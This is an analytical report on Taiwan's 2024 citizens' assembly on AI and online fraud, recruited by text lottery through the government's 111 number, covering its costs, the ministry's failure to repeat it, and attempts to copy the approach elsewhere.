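The lottery relied on the 111 platform as a trusted way to reach people by text. The platform was quick to build. The cabinet approved the relevant version of its anti-fraud plan in June 2023, and the platform was ready by the end of September. The public took longer to get used to it. In early 2024 the ministry expected agencies to have sent 100 million texts by the end of that year, but they did not reach that number until around the middle of 2025. By the end of 2025 more than 600 agencies were using the platform, according to the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature. The lottery also relied on the government's link-shortening service, which by then had produced more than 45,000 short links.

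A trusted number also has to be protected from forgery. The October 2025 report describes the identifiers added to each text that June as a defence against illegal 2G base stations. This supports the Cofacts volunteer's explanation of the suspected forgeries.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that, at the end of 2024, each Taiwanese operator's 5G signal reached at least 90 per cent of the population, and the best reached 98.17 per cent. In remote areas, fixed connections of 100 megabits per second were available to 89 per cent. A video discussion needs only a few megabits per second, so another country could hold one on much slower connections. It would still have to check whether poorer households could afford the data, which coverage figures don't measure.

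The university had already run two national deliberative polls with Stanford, so it did not have to learn the method. The ministry also had useful contacts. At Yale, 何 and 薛 joined a discussion led by Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, who explained the platform and announced the coming event in Taiwan. The list of participants also includes Teddy Lee of OpenAI, who spoke for the company when Tang presented the results in April.

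Other countries can use the same platform, as organisers in Finland, Nepal, Japan and the United States have done, but they would need a local team that can write a balanced manual. They would also need speech recognition that works in participants' languages, because the software relies on live transcripts. A country with several main languages might have to group participants by language, which would make it harder for different communities to talk to each other.

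Half a day is too short to explain an unfamiliar issue and then discuss it, but by March 2024 many people in Taiwan had already seen a fake celebrity advertisement. The ministry had also spent part of 2023 choosing the subject through open voting and workshops, which the estimate doesn't include. Only some of that work should be included, because it had other uses. Tang told the British officials that the results also helped align TAIDE, Taiwan's publicly funded language model, with local concerns.

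A government first needs people to have internet connections, since those without them cannot take part online. It then needs a credible way to invite people at random, which need not be a text message. A country with a good population register could send letters for a similar price per reply. Building a number like 111 for a single assembly would make little sense. Taiwan built 111 to fight fraud, and using it for the lottery added little cost.

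### The promised repeats

In April 2024 Tang told the AI companies about a plan to hold at least two assemblies a year. Tang left office on 20 May, and there is no sign that the ministry has held another national lottery since.

The ministry's performance report for 2024 has an entry on creating channels for dialogue and participation in a democratic society. It describes an international hackathon on using digital technology to reach net-zero emissions, which attracted 77 proposals from 34 countries. Another entry lists 13 workshops and other events to gather opinions on a digital wallet for official documents. Neither entry mentions a citizens' assembly, although the ministry held one that March.

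The reports to the legislature follow the same pattern. In October 2025 the ministry described the AI evaluation centre's work with companies and a meeting where 28 government bodies shared their experience of testing AI. In 2024 the ministry had wanted public opinion to inform the centre's criteria, but its account of the centre's work in 2025 includes no new public deliberation. The April 2026 report's passages on participation describe another hackathon and projects in which volunteer programmers build digital services with local governments.

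The best occasion for a second assembly was Taiwan's AI Basic Act, a framework law for the government's approach to AI. The ministry took over the bill in February 2025, and the legislature passed it on 23 December. The first point of consensus from the March 2024 event had been that the government should involve the public in AI regulation. In July and August 2025, however, the ministry discussed the AI industry and data governance with 57 experts from companies, universities and research institutes. For the risk categories that follow from the Act, it consulted experts and industry more widely, and asked specialists in children's rights, gender and human rights to help assess AI's effects.

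Two national events a year would have been a prominent part of the ministry's work, so they would probably have appeared in these passages. Another public body or a university may still have organised an assembly that the ministry had no reason to report.

The change of leadership is a likelier reason than lack of money for the ministry not repeating the lottery. After May 2024 the ministry organised its policies around fighting fraud, developing the digital economy and making networks more resilient. The Anti-Fraud Act passed that July, so the ministry no longer needed evidence of public support for it. The ministry did cite budget cuts in 2025 when it reduced its plans to subsidise AI companies, but the estimated cost of the lottery was only about 0.02 per cent of the NT$15.2 billion that the ministry spent in 2024.

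Most of the equipment used for the lottery is still in place. Since January 2026, agencies have been able to order texts from the government's 111 number directly through a new joint contract. Local governments, city and county councils and public schools can use the platform as long as the texts are for official business and link only to government domains. A city could therefore run its own text-message lottery without waiting for the ministry.

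### Imitators elsewhere

There is no well-documented case of another government copying the text-message lottery at national scale. France recruits by calling random phone numbers, but it was already doing so five years before Taiwan's event.

Some projects have borrowed other parts of Taiwan's approach. Engaged California, an online programme the state government launched in February 2025, presented Taiwan as a model. It first asked residents about recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires, and anyone affected could sign up, so it resembled the ministry's open consultations of 2023 more than the lottery. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which ask people in many countries about AI, recruit through online panels. Open sign-up and online panels are easier to organise than a random draw, but neither avoids self-selection.

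Taiwan's example has spread further as an argument than as a practice. *Want to solve deepfakes?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, recommended asking citizens what to do. It appeared in January 2026, in the week the European Union began formally investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised deepfakes. The article opens with Tang's comparison of social media to fire, which can warm a camp or burn out of control. It argues that assemblies can bridge the gap between treating people as voters and treating them as consumers, and that technology companies' attempts to consult the public are unlikely to work by themselves.

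Taiwan's ministry was seeking support for powers it did not yet have, whereas the European Union already has a law under which it can fine xAI up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A citizens' assembly could still advise on how strictly to enforce that law, or on what it fails to cover. But a cross-section of the population might include few victims of sexualised deepfakes, so the organisers would have to call witnesses to describe the victims' experience. An assembly for the whole Union would also need a trusted way to reach people in 27 countries, and discussion software that works in 24 official languages.
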